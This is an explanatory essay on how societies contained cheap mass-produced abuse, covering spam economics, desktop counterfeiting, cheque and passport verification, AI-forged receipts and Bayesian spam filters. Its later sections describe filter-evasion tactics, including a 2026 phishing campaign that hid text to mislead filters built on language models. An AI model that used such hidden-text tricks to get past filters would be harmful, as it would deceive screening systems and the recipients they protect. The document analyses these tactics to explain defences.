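# Which countermeasures against mass-produced content worked, from desktop forgery to AI agents

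## What happens when content becomes cheap to produce?

Cheap content abuse is harmful activity that is profitable only because each item costs almost nothing to produce or send. Examples include junk email, bank cheques forged on an office laser printer, and web pages published by the thousand to catch search traffic. Such abuse followed desktop publishing in the 1980s, email in the 1990s and mass web publishing in the 2000s. Each time, banks, mail providers, search engines and legislators tried to contain it, with uneven results. In the 2020s, AI systems began to produce and send text, images and code with little human direction. Some of the older measures may also work against this agent-generated content, but others depended on conditions that AI agents may remove.

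Someone has to make, copy and deliver any published item, and the recipient has to check it, all of which takes money or effort. Checking may mean judging whether a cheque is genuine, an offer is honest, or a message deserves an answer. The costs of copying and delivery fell the most. In *Digital Economics*, Goldfarb and Tucker (2019) put the cost of replicating digital goods at zero and of transporting them at approximately zero, and they name spam among the resulting "public bads".

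They also list verification among the costs that digital technology lowered, but they use the term narrowly, for the cost of certifying that a person or firm is trustworthy, as an online seller's ratings do. A good rating helps a buyer choose a seller, but the buyer still has to read his own mail. Review cost, the time or money a recipient spends judging one item, has fallen much more slowly than the other three because a person usually has to look at the item at some point. Software can do part of the judging, and much of the history of spam consists of attempts to make it do so.

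### Four technologies

Before the mid-1980s, anyone who wanted a page to look professionally printed had to pay a typesetter. *LaserWriter Revolution* (Danish, 1985) put a print shop's charge for setting and composing a single tabloid page at $35 to $45. A year later, about $10,000 bought a Macintosh computer, a layout program and a laser printer that did the same job, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *For $10,000, you can put a type shop on your desk top*. One software firm that had been sending out 15,000 to 20,000 pages a year for typesetting started using the equipment in January and had recovered its costs by August.

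Forgers could also buy cheap desktop publishing software and laser printers. *Check fraud rose 136% over two years, ABA finds* (Nielsen) reported that the American Bankers Association counted 537,000 cases of cheque fraud in 1991 and 1.27 million in 1993, and that it blamed mainly these tools. Losses rose more slowly, from $568 million to $815 million, so the average fraud got smaller. Banks had to clear cheques by government deadlines, and the chairman of the association's fraud task force reckoned that one extra day would let them scrutinise 30% more. It is unclear how much of the rise the printers caused, since the bankers' figures show only that the two coincided. Wood (1993), in *Don't try this at home*, an early article on "desktop forgery", quoted an FBI document examiner who was seeing more computer-made documents but about the same total amount of document fraud. Wood also gave an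 estimate of fewer than 600 qualified document examiners in the United States and Canada, and said that training took about two years.

Email made mass delivery cheap, as the laser printer had done for typesetting. The earliest digital spam recorded in Ferrara's *The History of Digital Spam* (2019) is a 1978 announcement by the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation to just over 400 users of ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. In 1994 two immigration lawyers, Canter and Siegel, advertised their services to more than six thousand discussion groups on Usenet, a network of public message boards, and bulk email soon followed the same pattern. By 1998 a customer could download over 35 million email addresses from one website and be "set up in 15 minutes", its co-owner said in Globe's *The facts of spam* (1998). Econlib's *Consuming Spam Mail* argues that paper junk mail had never grown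 like this because even bulk-rate postage made it uneconomical to write to everybody, whereas internet providers charged flat fees. By 2012 senders were putting out about 100 billion spam emails a day, according to Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Spam* (2012).

On the web, readers come to the page, usually through a search engine, so a publisher who ranks well pays almost nothing for each extra visitor. Ferrara dates the first manipulation of search results to the late 1990s, when spammers built link farms, groups of sites that link to one another to look important. Content farms, which mass-produce pages to earn search traffic and advertising money, emerged in the following decade. Each visit earns very little, but a page can stay up for years, and it makes a profit once its advertising has earned more than the writer's fee. That fee was the main cost left, and content farms kept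 it low. Search engines and readers were left to check the pages, and readers had to open a page before they could tell that it had little in it.

AI agents make the writing itself cheaper. A spammer in the 1990s could send one text to a million people, whereas an agent can write a different text for each of them and answer those who reply. It can also produce work that only an expert can judge, such as a pull request, a proposed change to a software project that a maintainer must review. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, while human time and experience set a floor under the cost of verifying the output. They point out that the first popular AI products produced things a person can verify in seconds, like chat replies, pictures and short pieces of code. Longer and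 more consequential work takes more time to verify.

The paper by Catalini and colleagues is a theoretical model, and it does not measure how fast the gap is widening. An obvious objection is that AI can also do the checking, at the same falling price. Catalini and colleagues answer that an AI checker may share the blind spots of the AI that did the work, so its approval would create false confidence. Whether that is likely depends largely on what the recipient has to find out. It is plausible for a subtle error in a long program, but less so for crude bulk mail, because a filter can detect that a message resembles a million others without understanding it deeply.

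### The break-even response rate

How cheap does sending have to be before abuse pays? For anyone who mails strangers in the hope of a sale, the answer comes from one division:

break-even response rate = cost per message / profit per sale

The break-even response rate is the share of recipients who must respond for a mailing to cover its cost. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) gives costs for three ways of sending. The table below uses those costs to calculate break-even rates, assuming a profit of $50 on each sale. "Retail" spam is spam that an advertiser buys from a sending service, and a botnet is a network of hijacked computers controlled by one operator.

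| Way of sending | Cost per thousand messages | Break-even response rate | Messages per sale needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postal mail | $250 to $1,000 | 0.5% to 2% | 50 to 200 |
| Retail spam | $0.10 to $0.50 | 0.0002% to 0.001% | 100,000 to 500,000 |
| Botnet spam | $0.03 | 0.00006% | about 1.7 million |

At $250 per thousand, for example, a letter costs 25 cents, and 0.25 divided by 50 is 0.005, or 0.5%. (Rao and Reiley's own table prints 2 to 10% for postal mail. That range would fit a profit of some $10 to $12.50 a sale, so it looks like a slip.)

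A postal advertiser who picks the wrong two hundred households loses real money, so he has a reason to choose his recipients with some care. A botnet spammer has no such reason, because adding an address is worthwhile if there is a better than one in 1.7 million chance that its owner will buy, and hardly anybody is that unlikely a customer. *Enforcing Bulk Mail Classification* cites a figure that 8% of internet users bought something from spam in 2003. Response rates per message were much lower. In one botnet that researchers infiltrated, they fell below even the break-even rate in the table, which suggests that its owners were paying less than the market price to send spam.

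Blocking changes the sum. Suppose that a share *b* of the messages never reaches anyone. The sender still pays for all of them, so each message that gets through effectively costs 1/(1 − *b*) times as much, and the response rate needed among the people who see it rises by the same factor:

break-even rate among those reached = cost per message / ((1 − *b*) × profit per sale)

If mail providers block 90% of a mailing, the response rate the sender needs from delivered messages to break even goes up tenfold. At 99% it goes up a hundredfold, and at 99.9% a thousandfold. Going from 99% to 99.9% therefore multiplies the required rate by ten, just as blocking the first 90% did, although a user would notice only that a few remaining messages had disappeared.

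William Yerazunis, who wrote a filter called MailFilter, used this effect to argue for better filters. In a talk summarised by USENIX, an association of computing researchers, he argued that if blocking 99.9% of spam became normal, it would disrupt the economics of spam. Rao and Reiley's prices partly support him. Getting a thousand retail spam messages delivered would then cost $100 to $500, about the same as cheap postal mail. But a thousand delivered from a botnet would still cost only $30, and one buyer among roughly 1,700 readers would be enough to cover the spammer's costs.

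The formula also omits the work of finding advertisers, disguising messages and replacing lost hijacked machines, which isn't reflected in a price per thousand. It treats *b* as fixed, but in practice a sender who sees his mail blocked will reword it or send it from somewhere else. It can be used to work out whether a mailing is profitable, but not how large the mailing will be. A spammer whose margin has shrunk but not vanished may well send more.

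### What spam cost

Rao and Reiley estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants who used them grossed about $200 million worldwide. Other people lost about $100 for every dollar the trade took in. One of their comparisons was with car theft, which cost society about $10 billion and brought thieves about $1 billion, according to *The economics of spam* (Hern, 2012), which took the figures from their article.

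Most of the $20 billion is the value of the time people spend dealing with spam. The economist Joshua Gans, who had discussed the paper at a conference, went through the arithmetic in Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012). Rao and Reiley allowed five seconds for each message that gets past the filters and valued the time at $25 an hour, which adds up to $14 billion a year. That implies a little over a billion such messages a day, or about 1% of all spam sent. Rao and Reiley added $6.5 billion for business spending on anti-spam technology, a figure that Gans called a guess and compared to the annual revenue of the security firm Symantec.

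Gans doubted the five-second estimate. The people he asked needed about one second, which would put the value of the lost time at $2.8 billion. He also noted that the technology figure treats businesses' payments to security firms as a loss but leaves out the benefit to those firms. The revenue estimate is just as uncertain. Gans and Hern both report about $300 million, while the published abstract gives $200 million. Hern also quotes a passage in which the $20 billion is a worldwide cost, not an American one. Caslon Analytics, in a guide to information crime, lists two older estimates for the United States in 2003 alone, $10 billion and $87 billion, and objects that such figures seem to assume that people examine every message before deleting it.

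The ratio of 100 to 1 is therefore too uncertain to rely on, but it is much more certain that the costs exceed the revenue. Even with Gans's estimate of one second per message and the higher revenue figure, the costs come to about $31 for each dollar earned. At $25 an hour, five seconds of a recipient's time are worth about 3.5 cents, none of which the sender pays. That is more than a thousand times what a botnet spammer pays to send the message, and even one second is worth over two hundred times as much.

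### Six countermeasures and a test of success

Most countermeasures tried against the abuse of mass-produced content change one of the terms in the break-even formula. Content filtering accepts or rejects an item based on what it contains. A reputation system uses the past conduct of the sender or source, often with a blocklist, a shared list of senders or addresses to refuse. Both raise the share of messages that never arrive. A charge on senders requires them to spend money, computation, effort or quota on each item, though some advocates value the effort mainly as a sign that the sender is serious. Legal deterrence threatens penalties, which a calculating spammer would add to his costs, weighted by the chance of being caught. Payment intervention closes the accounts through which abuse earns money, so that even a willing customer yields no profit. Provenance, verifiable information about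 where an item came from and how its maker produced it, mostly works outside the formula, by making items easier for recipients to check.

A countermeasure worked if it reduced the harm that reached people, placed only a tolerable burden on honest senders, and kept that harm down after abusers adapted. A measure can easily meet some of these conditions but not others.

Harm should be measured by the effect on people, because the volume sent can be a poor guide to it. Spammers sent 100 billion messages a day in 2012, but users had to deal with only about one in a hundred. Countermeasures should be judged against what would have happened without them, which is hard to know. Rao and Reiley estimated that without private investment in anti-spam technology, users would receive a hundred times as much spam, at a cost of over $1 trillion. They cautioned against taking the number literally, since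 people would probably have given up on email first.

Countermeasures burden honest senders with fees, delays and, above all, false positives, which are honest items that a filter or a bank wrongly treats as abusive. Gans wondered whether email that is open to strangers was worth defending, and thought that people might prefer a closed circle of correspondents. Hern went further and expected free, unsolicited email from anyone to end. Email has stayed open. Closing it to strangers would have stopped the spam, but it would also have blocked job applicants and readers sending corrections.

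Adaptation is the hardest part to judge, because a measure tends to look best just after it is introduced. When one big spammer was shut down in 2009, global email traffic fell by a third, Conversable Economist notes. That drop proves the spammer was big, but whether the shutdown worked depends on how much of the traffic came back through other machines. Rao and Reiley warn that proposals for ending spam may go wrong by ignoring spammers' ability to adapt.

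## How were desktop forgeries of money and documents contained?

Anyone who doubts a document can examine its paper, ink or layout for features that are hard to forge, or check it against a record the issuer controls. That record might be a company's list of the cheques it has written, or a government's digital signature on a passport chip. Scanners and laser printers made examination much less reliable. They did little to weaken checks against issuers' records, because even a perfect copy of a company's cheque does not add an entry to the company's list.

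In *The dark side of desktop*, Potts (1994) tested how well printed security features resisted copying with office equipment, using three scanners and three colour printers to copy a sample sheet. The aim was a copy that would pass a quick glance but probably not a rigorous inspection. Some features resisted better than others, but the equipment produced passable copies. Manufacturers kept inventing new features. Science News' *Shining True* describes one from Xerox, a second image hidden in the gloss of a laser print, which photocopiers and scanners cannot reproduce. It protects a prescription only if the pharmacist knows to look for the image and tilts the page to see it.

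### Banknotes

A shopkeeper cannot check a $20 note with the Federal Reserve, so the defence of paper money depends mostly on examining the note itself. Forgers who used printing presses had to print large batches to recover the cost of the press, and large batches helped the police trace them. The National Research Council's *Counterfeit Deterrent Features for the Next-Generation Currency Design* (1993) warned that colour copiers and printers would change this. About 90% of counterfeits still came from lithographic presses, but the value of those made on office copiers had grown from $1 million in 1990 to between $6 million and $8 million in 1992. In nine months the Secret Service, which investigates counterfeiting in the United States, had also recorded 205 apparently unrelated cases of ink-jet notes, averaging eleven notes each. The council's committee considered casual counterfeiters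 a greater threat than professionals, because people who each printed a few notes would be virtually impossible to track.

The committee was right about the method. Dennis Lynch, who ran the Secret Service's counterfeit division, told a U.S. House of Representatives hearing, *Counterfeiting Using Personal Computers* (1998), that ink-jet notes made up 0.5% of counterfeit money in fiscal 1995, 19% in 1997 and 43% in the first five months of 1998. Later official figures cover all digital methods. The government's *Deterrence Fact Sheet* put the digital share at under 1% in 1995 and nearly 40% in 2002. The Economist's *Band aid* gives a rise from 1% to 40% in a decade, which is about right for the years to 2002. The share then reached 54% in 2005, according to the National Research Council's *Is That Real?* (2006), and nearly 60% by fiscal 2013, according to Nextgov's *How Inkjet Printers Are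 Changing the Art of Counterfeit Money* (2014). These figures are calculated on slightly different bases, but most of the growth seems to have come in the three years before 1998.

American notes were easy to counterfeit at the time. *Counterfeit U.S. Currency Abroad* (1996), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, called their security features outdated. A month later the Treasury issued a new $100 note with a watermark, ink that changes colour when tilted, and printing too fine for a copier to reproduce. Redesigned notes in lower denominations followed over the next few years.

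An office printer can only imitate these features crudely, but that helps only if people check for them. At the 1998 hearing, the Secret Service presented $50,000 in printer-made notes that people in Newark had accepted in a single month. Lynch said that many of them should not have fooled anyone. The subcommittee's chairman, who had sat through several briefings on the new features, admitted that he probably wouldn't look twice at such a note. According to an official fact sheet, *Counterfeit Deterrence*, counterfeiters often didn't try to reproduce the features and hoped that nobody would check.

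Central banks also tried to stop office equipment from copying money. In 1993 Wood reported that Canon was adding a sensor to its colour copiers that would detect US currency and make the copier eject a black page. The central banks of the G10, a group of large economies, authorised a broader system in 2000 and announced it in the Bank for International Settlements' *Central banks and technology industry join to combat banknote counterfeiting* (2004). The system enables computers and imaging tools to detect a protected banknote and block its capture or reproduction. Two months before the announcement, GCN (2004) had reported that Adobe had built this kind of detection into its image editor, Photoshop, and that the banks had asked the company to keep it quiet. The system is still in use, and Currency News reports that 35 central banks have extended their contract for its watermark technology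 to the end of 2029.

The National Research Council judged in 2006 that these blocks undoubtedly deterred casual counterfeiting but would not stop a determined hacker. It offered no measurements. The digital share of counterfeits was higher in 2013 than before the system's launch, but the blocks may still have helped, since manufacturers phased them in and nobody knows how many people gave up when a printer blocked them. They did not stop one woman who, according to Nextgov, made up to $20,000 in fake $50 and $100 notes over two years on a Hewlett-Packard printer, using genuine $5 notes as her paper.

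Many colour copiers and laser printers also mark each page with a pattern of tiny yellow dots. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, decoded the pattern from one line of printers, and its *Tiny Dots Show Where and When You Made Your Print* reported that the pattern contained the date, the time and the printer's serial number. Investigators can use the dots to trace a note to a machine, though the dots don't stop anyone from printing it. Lynch called them "quite effective" in 1998 without giving numbers. Their reach was limited, because only about $2.2 million of the $31.3 million in digital counterfeits that people in the United States accepted in fiscal 2005 came from copiers and laser printers. The rest came from ink-jets, perhaps because the dots drove forgers to them, or perhaps because ink-jets were cheaper. Honest owners of the marked machines were also putting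 a traceable code on everything they printed, mostly without knowing it.

In *Estimating the Volume of Counterfeit U.S. Currency in Circulation*, Judson (2025) estimates that about 1 in 80,000 notes within the United States is counterfeit, and at most 1 in 40,000. That is well below the 1 in 10,000 estimated in the U.S. Treasury's *The Use and Counterfeiting of United States Currency Abroad, Part 3* (2006). But Judson's data show that the value of the counterfeits people accept has risen.

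| Fiscal year | Counterfeits passed in the US | Suspected fake $100 notes per million processed by the Federal Reserve |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | $39.7 million | 41.3 |
| 2008 | $64.1 million | 17.3 |
| 2016 | $81.6 million | 11.4 |
| 2023 | $102.0 million | 7.6 |

The estimated rate improved partly because the value of dollars in circulation more than quadrupled between 2001 and 2023. Hoarded notes lower the rate without making shops any safer. Hoarding affects the Federal Reserve's own counts less, because they cover only notes that return to it, but commercial banks screen those notes first and may have become better at catching fakes. The $102 million in losses is small, at about 30 cents per US resident, though after inflation it is a little under one and a half times the figure for 2000. Euro counterfeits are also rare. The ECB's *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025*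 (2026) reports that authorities withdrew 444,000 fakes in 2025, which was 20% fewer than in 2024 and equal to 14 for every million genuine notes.

Official accounts differ on which measure deserves the credit. The National Research Council gave much of it to the Secret Service, because the dollar had only 5 counterfeits per million notes, against 65 for the euro and 160 for the pound. This comparison is weak, because the U.S. Treasury estimate from the same year works out at 100 per million, and 5 per million is close to the rate the Federal Reserve found after other banks had removed most of the fakes. The council also cited a fall in seizures abroad, from $350 million in 1995 to $20 million in 2005, as police closed large operations. That is better evidence, but it concerns professionals with presses, not the amateurs the 1993 committee had feared.

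The council hoped that trained cashiers and machines would stop amateurs. Manufacturers told it that even basic note readers caught 90% of domestic counterfeits. Judson attributes the later decline in counterfeiting at least partly to more secure notes and public education, but concedes that nobody can separate the causes with certainty. The timing favours this explanation, since the rate at which the Federal Reserve found counterfeits fell most sharply between 2000 and about 2010, as new designs replaced old ones. Neither the council nor Judson gives the main credit to software blocks or tracking dots.

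Counterfeiters also had to pass their notes, and printers did not make that easier. A fake note earns nothing until someone accepts it, and the forger or an accomplice usually has to hand it over in person. Judson notes that fakes rarely survive more than a couple of transactions, and that passing them gets harder as local shops and police become alert. Delivery therefore still added to the forger's costs in the break-even formula, even after printing became almost free.

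In 1999 the Secret Service opened a website where banks can compare a suspect note's identifying marks with those of known counterfeits. More than 23,000 users had registered by the end of 2005, according to the U.S. Treasury. Like any blocklist, the site works best against large batches and cannot identify a new counterfeit that has not yet been recorded.

### Cheques

Cheques are easier to protect than cash, because the bank that has to pay a cheque knows who is supposed to have written it. But in the late 1980s, tellers still relied mainly on what they could see. Wood describes a gang that used a stolen Macintosh to pass more than $100,000 in bogus cheques in Austin, Texas. A teller finally recognised the woman the gang kept sending into banks. Donn Parker, a computer-crime expert Wood interviewed, was already urging companies to exchange orders and invoices directly between computers,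 because he expected paper to become so vulnerable.

For cheques, American banks began to offer business customers a service called positive pay, which compares each cheque with the issuer's own list:

1. When a company writes cheques, it sends its bank a file with the number, date and amount of each one, and often the payee's name.
2. When someone presents a cheque, the bank's machines read the account and cheque numbers, which are printed along the bottom, and the amount.
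3. The bank looks up the cheque in the file. If the details agree and nobody has cashed it before, the bank pays.
4. If anything differs, the bank sends the company an image of the cheque, and the company decides by a set deadline whether to pay it.

The quality of the forgery makes no difference here. A flawless copy with a new amount fails, and so does a second copy of a cheque that the bank has already paid. If a clerk mistypes an entry, a genuine cheque is wrongly flagged, but the company can usually clear it the same day. The main gap arises when the file leaves out the payee's name, because a thief can then change only the name on a stolen cheque and still get a match.

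American law gave banks a reason to build this system. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted for payments, a bank may charge a customer's account only for cheques the customer authorised, so a bank that pays a forgery normally bears the loss. It has only until midnight of the next banking day to return a bad cheque. Revisions in 1990 let courts divide some losses according to who had been careless. Banks also wrote into their account agreements that customers who declined positive pay would bear the losses it could have prevented. In 2010 a federal court in Minnesota upheld such a clause in a case about a food company that had declined the service. After that, companies also had good reason to keep the lists.

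Households seldom send their banks a list of the cheques they have written, and cheque fraud has returned through accounts that lack one. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, received more than 350,000 reports of suspected cheque fraud in 2021 and over 680,000 in 2022. Thieves were stealing cheques from the post and altering them. A stolen cheque has genuine paper and a genuine signature, so a teller who examines it closely may find nothing wrong.

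### Passports

A border officer may be thousands of miles from the office that issued a passport and cannot telephone it about every traveller. Since the mid-2000s, governments have dealt with this by storing a signed statement from the issuer on a chip in the passport. The issuing country puts the holder's details and photograph on the chip and computes a hash of each, a short string that changes if anyone alters the data. It then signs the list of hashes with a private key that it keeps secret. An inspection under the standard of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, goes roughly like this:

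1. The reader scans the printed lines at the bottom of the photo page and uses them to unlock the chip.
2. It reads the data, computes the hashes again and compares them with the signed list. An altered name or photograph produces a mismatch.
3. It checks the signature on the list with the issuer's public key. It also checks that the key is genuine, using a certificate that the issuing country has shared in advance. A forger who invents a whole passport cannot produce a valid signature.
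4. In many passports, the chip also has to answer a random challenge with a secret key that never leaves it. Someone who has copied the data to another chip does not have that key.
5. An officer or a camera compares the stored photograph with the traveller, to catch a person using someone else's passport.

The signature proves that the government issued those data, but the government may have been tricked into issuing them. In 2018 German activists obtained a genuine passport with a photograph that blended the faces of two women, one of them the European Union's foreign-policy chief. Such a photograph can match either person at the border. Since May 2025 Germany has required passport photographs to come digitally from the passport office or an approved photographer, which makes it harder to submit a doctored one.

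The chip also helps only those who read it. A hotel clerk or landlord who looks only at the photo page is still relying on the physical document.

### Letters and memos

Nobody keeps a register of private letters, and a letterhead is only a design. The recipient can sometimes telephone the supposed author, but otherwise has to judge the document by its look and the circumstances around it. Wood's examples of such circumstances include a forged reference faxed with the local copy shop's number at the top, and a doctor's rewritten page that has one set of staple holes while the pages around it have seven. Such clues can be decisive, but they depend on the forger being careless.

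The best-known case is the Killian documents. On 8 September 2004, two months before a presidential election, the CBS programme *60 Minutes Wednesday* showed memos that criticised George W. Bush's service in the Texas Air National Guard in the early 1970s. They bore the name of his commander, Jerry Killian, who had died in 1984 and so could not be asked about them. CBS had only photocopies, which came from a former Guard officer, Bill Burkett. The memos were supposedly from Killian's personal files, so there was no official copy to compare them with.

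Within hours, people online pointed out that the letter spacing looked like a word processor's. A blogger typed one memo into Microsoft Word with its default settings and got a very close match. Defenders of the memos replied, correctly, that some typewriters of the period had proportional spacing and could print a small raised "th". The examiners CBS had consulted could not settle the matter because a photocopy doesn't preserve the ink or the pressure of the keys. Killian's former secretary said she had not typed the memos but thought they reflected his views. Burkett then admitted he had misled CBS about where he got them, and on 20 September the network said it could not prove they were authentic.

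In January 2005, an independent panel mainly criticized CBS for failing to authenticate the memos or trace where they came from before the broadcast. A typography expert it consulted concluded that the memos came from a computer, but the panel itself made no definite finding. Examination discredited the memos, but it took twelve days and the attention of a great many people, and a more careful forger would have given them less to find. Few letters get that much scrutiny. Bush's official service records were easier to check, because a reporter who doubted one could ask the Pentagon for its copy.

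### Receipts and identity papers made with AI

Image generators have brought the same problem to documents that people usually submit as pictures. An expense receipt has no watermark or special paper, and a photograph hides whatever the paper might have shown. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported figures from AppZen, a company that sells expense-checking software. About 14% of the fraudulent documents that AppZen caught in September were AI-made, compared with none a year earlier. Ramp, another vendor, said its new software had flagged more than $1 million in fraudulent invoices within 90 days. Both companies profit from alarm about fakes, and AppZen's figure is a share of the fraud it detected, not of all receipts. That figure may be too low if the better fakes got through. Signed metadata or a watermark can identify an AI image, but only if the generator added it and nobody removed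 it.

An employer can check the payment instead of judging the picture of a receipt. If staff use a company card, the card issuer's record shows the merchant, date and amount, and an invented meal has no matching charge. The record does not usually show what was bought, so an employee could still attach a false receipt for office supplies to a real charge for something else. Cash purchases have no such record.

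Governments are also moving invoices towards checks with the issuer, mainly to stop tax fraud. Italy has required most businesses to send invoices through a government platform since 2019, and Poland began requiring it of large companies in February 2026. A customer in such a system can disregard a convincing PDF that never went through the platform. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have also had to check whether the name on a transfer matches the account number, which helps against forged invoices that give a real supplier's name and a criminal's account. Neither check can establish that anyone delivered the goods.

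An image generator can imitate a passport's photo page, but it cannot produce the government's digital signature stored on the chip, however realistic its pictures become. In April 2025 a Polish entrepreneur, Borys Musielak, used ChatGPT to make a replica of his own passport in about five minutes. The replica was an image of the photo page and had no chip. He argued that it would probably get through many automated identity checks, though he did not show that a bank had accepted it. He recommended that companies stop relying on photographs and verify chips or digital identities instead.

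Most modern phones can read a passport chip, so a bank can run much of the border check on a customer at home. The bank must still confirm that the person holding the phone owns the passport, and a forger can attack that step with a fake video of a face. A typical American driving licence also has no signed chip. Many services therefore accept a photograph when the document has no chip or the customer cannot get the phone to read it, and a forger can choose that route.

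## How well does filtering by content work?

Nobody keeps a register of genuine emails, so a spam filter has to work from the message and any data that arrives with it. The crudest content filter is a hand-written rule. In *A Plan for Spam* (2002), the programmer Paul Graham reported that rejecting every message containing the word "click" would have stopped 79.7% of his spam, with 1.2% false positives. He spent about six months writing rules like this, but stricter rules caught the last few percent of spam only by rejecting more legitimate mail.

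The alternative was software that learned from a user's own mail which words point to spam. *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, by Sahami, Dumais and colleagues, described such a filter in 1998. Graham built a simpler one four years later without knowing of their work. Both filters use Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a probability as evidence comes in.

### How a Bayesian filter works

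Graham's version works like this:

1. The user sorts old mail into spam and good mail. Graham had about 4,000 messages of each.
2. The software counts how often each word occurs in the two collections. It includes the headers, the lines that record the sender and the message's route.
3. It gives each word a spam probability *p*, using the word's count in spam (*b*), its count in good mail (*g*), and the number of messages in each collection (*B* and *G*):

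   p = (b / B) / (b / B + 2g / G)

4. When a new message arrives, the software picks the fifteen words whose probabilities are furthest from 0.5 and combines them:

   P = p₁p₂…pₙ / (p₁p₂…pₙ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ))

5. If *P* is above 0.9, the message goes to the spam folder. Each message the user deletes as spam joins the spam collection, so the probabilities keep up with new spam.

Graham counted each occurrence in good mail twice to make the filter more lenient. A word that occurs 200 times in 4,000 spam messages and ten times in 4,000 good ones therefore gets a score of 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.005), or about 0.91, instead of 0.95. He also kept every word's score between 0.01 and 0.99.

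In his mail, "sex" had a spam probability of 0.97 and "sexy" 0.99. If only these two words count in a message, the top of the formula is 0.97 × 0.99 = 0.9603. The bottom adds 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.0003 to that, so *P* is 0.9603 / 0.9606, or 99.97%.

The same calculation is easier to follow in odds. A probability of 0.97 means odds of about 32 to 1, and 0.99 means 99 to 1, which multiply to about 3,200 to 1. If the message also contains "perl", a programming language that had a probability of 0.01 because it turned up in Graham's legitimate mail, that word exactly cancels "sexy". The odds fall back to 32 to 1, and the message is still spam. If it also contains "python", another language with a probability of 0.01, the odds drop to about 1 to 3 and the message reaches Graham. It wouldn't reach someone who never writes about programming, because both words would be neutral for that person.

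The formula treats each word as independent evidence. But "sex" and "sexy" tend to occur together, so it partly counts the same clue twice and produces a probability that is too extreme. Sahami and colleagues doubted the accuracy of their own filter's probabilities for this reason. Graham also assumed that a message is as likely to be spam as not before its words are considered. He explained in *Better Bayesian Filtering* (2003) that the proportion of spam in his mail changed too much from hour to hour to be useful. The assumption does little harm in an inbox full of spam, but it would be a serious mistake where abuse is rare.

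### Why a false positive costs more than a missed spam

A missed spam takes the reader a second or so to deal with, but a false positive can lose them an order or a job offer, and they may never find out that the message existed. Graham pointed out that this danger grows as filters improve, because people stop checking a spam folder that seems to contain only spam.

A filter's threshold can reflect how much worse it is to lose an honest message than to let a spam through. If losing one is *k* times as bad, the filter should reject a message only when the odds that it is spam are better than *k* to 1. Sahami and colleagues required a probability of 99.9%, which implies that losing an honest message is 999 times as bad. Graham's threshold of 90% implies nine times as bad, but his filter was more cautious than that because it counted good mail double.

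Sahami and colleagues tested their filter under real conditions by training it on 2,593 messages that one user had received over a year, then running it on everything that arrived the following week. It caught 36 of 45 junk messages and wrongly rejected 3 of 177 legitimate ones. One of the three was a spam message that somebody had forwarded with a comment, and the other two were news stories about hype in the search-engine industry. The researchers judged that the user would have lost nothing important, but three wrongly rejected messages a week is still a lot for a filter the user has to trust.

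Graham's filter did much better. It missed four of the roughly 1,750 spam messages he received in a month, and he had so far counted five false positives among about 7,740 legitimate emails. The worst was an email that someone in Egypt had written entirely in capital letters. These results come from one programmer's inbox and a filter he built and trained himself, and Graham did not trust the false-positive figure because the numbers were so small.

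Another early filter had caught only 92% of spam, with 1.16% false positives. Graham thought the main reason was probably that it ignored the headers. In an earlier test on stored mail, Sahami and colleagues had added about twenty clues to their filter, such as the hour of sending and the type of domain the sender used. The share of junk caught rose from 94.3% to 98.3%, and the false positives disappeared. So even the first "content" filters worked partly because they used information about who had sent the message and how.

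Like Yerazunis, Graham hoped that good filters would eventually make spammers give up. Filters protected readers, but spammers kept sending, probably because botnets had made it so cheap.

### How spammers adapted

Misspelling a suspicious word gets it past a fixed list of words, but works only briefly against a Bayesian filter. Once a few copies have arrived, the misspelling becomes stronger evidence of spam than the correct spelling, because legitimate senders hardly ever use it. Spammers also put their text into images, which word filters couldn't read. Researchers responded with filters that analysed the images, and Ferrara lists examples from 2005 and 2006.

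A third tactic was to pad the message with irrelevant passages. This works best against filters that weigh every word, because harmless words dilute the suspicious ones. Graham's filter used only the fifteen most telling words, so the padding had to include words typical of the recipient's own mail. Two of the four spam messages that reached him that month happened to contain such words. A spammer can't easily do this on purpose for a million people with different filters. But he can keep adjusting a message until it passes a single filter that serves everyone, which is why Graham was pessimistic about shared filters.

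Padding is still in use. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) describes a phishing campaign that has sent more than a million emails since April, promising gift cards and reward points. The emails contained harmless stories and notes that the recipient could not see but a filter would read. Barracuda, which sells email security, says that hidden text can also mislead filters based on language models, and that AI lets attackers write different padding for every email at almost no cost. But hiding text is suspicious, much like misspelling. Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle* reports that hidden content is far more common in spam and other malicious email than in legitimate messages. A filter that compares a message's source with what appears on the screen can therefore treat hidden text as evidence that the message is malicious or spam.

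Graham was more worried about messages with nothing odd in them. He expected the "spam of the future" to be a neutral sentence and a link, and one of the four spams that got past his filter fit that description. The filter also had trouble with invitations to view a dating profile, and with offers of contract programming from Bulgaria, which used the same vocabulary as his real mail. He took some comfort in thinking that bland messages attract few customers. Content filtering relies on this trade-off between getting past the filter and persuading the reader, which a writer who can persuade in ordinary language avoids.

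### Votes from users, and from spammers

Graham wanted every user to train a separate filter, but webmail providers pooled their users' judgements, so one person's click on "spam" or "not spam" helps protect everyone else. Users sometimes disagree, however. *Improving Spam Filtering by Detecting Gray Mail* (2007) deals with messages that could reasonably count as either spam or good mail, which make filters hard to train and evaluate. The most reliable way to learn to recognise these messages was to look for mailings whose copies had received different labels.

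Spammers also began to vote on which mail was spam. Rao and Reiley reported that 63% of "not spam" votes at Yahoo in 2009 came from users who never voted "spam". It would be strange for real people to rescue good mail from the spam folder but never report any junk. In *Spam or ham*, Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) explained that spammers used bots to control large numbers of webmail accounts and had them vote "not spam" on incoming spam. This gave the filter wrong labels and let the spammers' addresses keep sending for longer.

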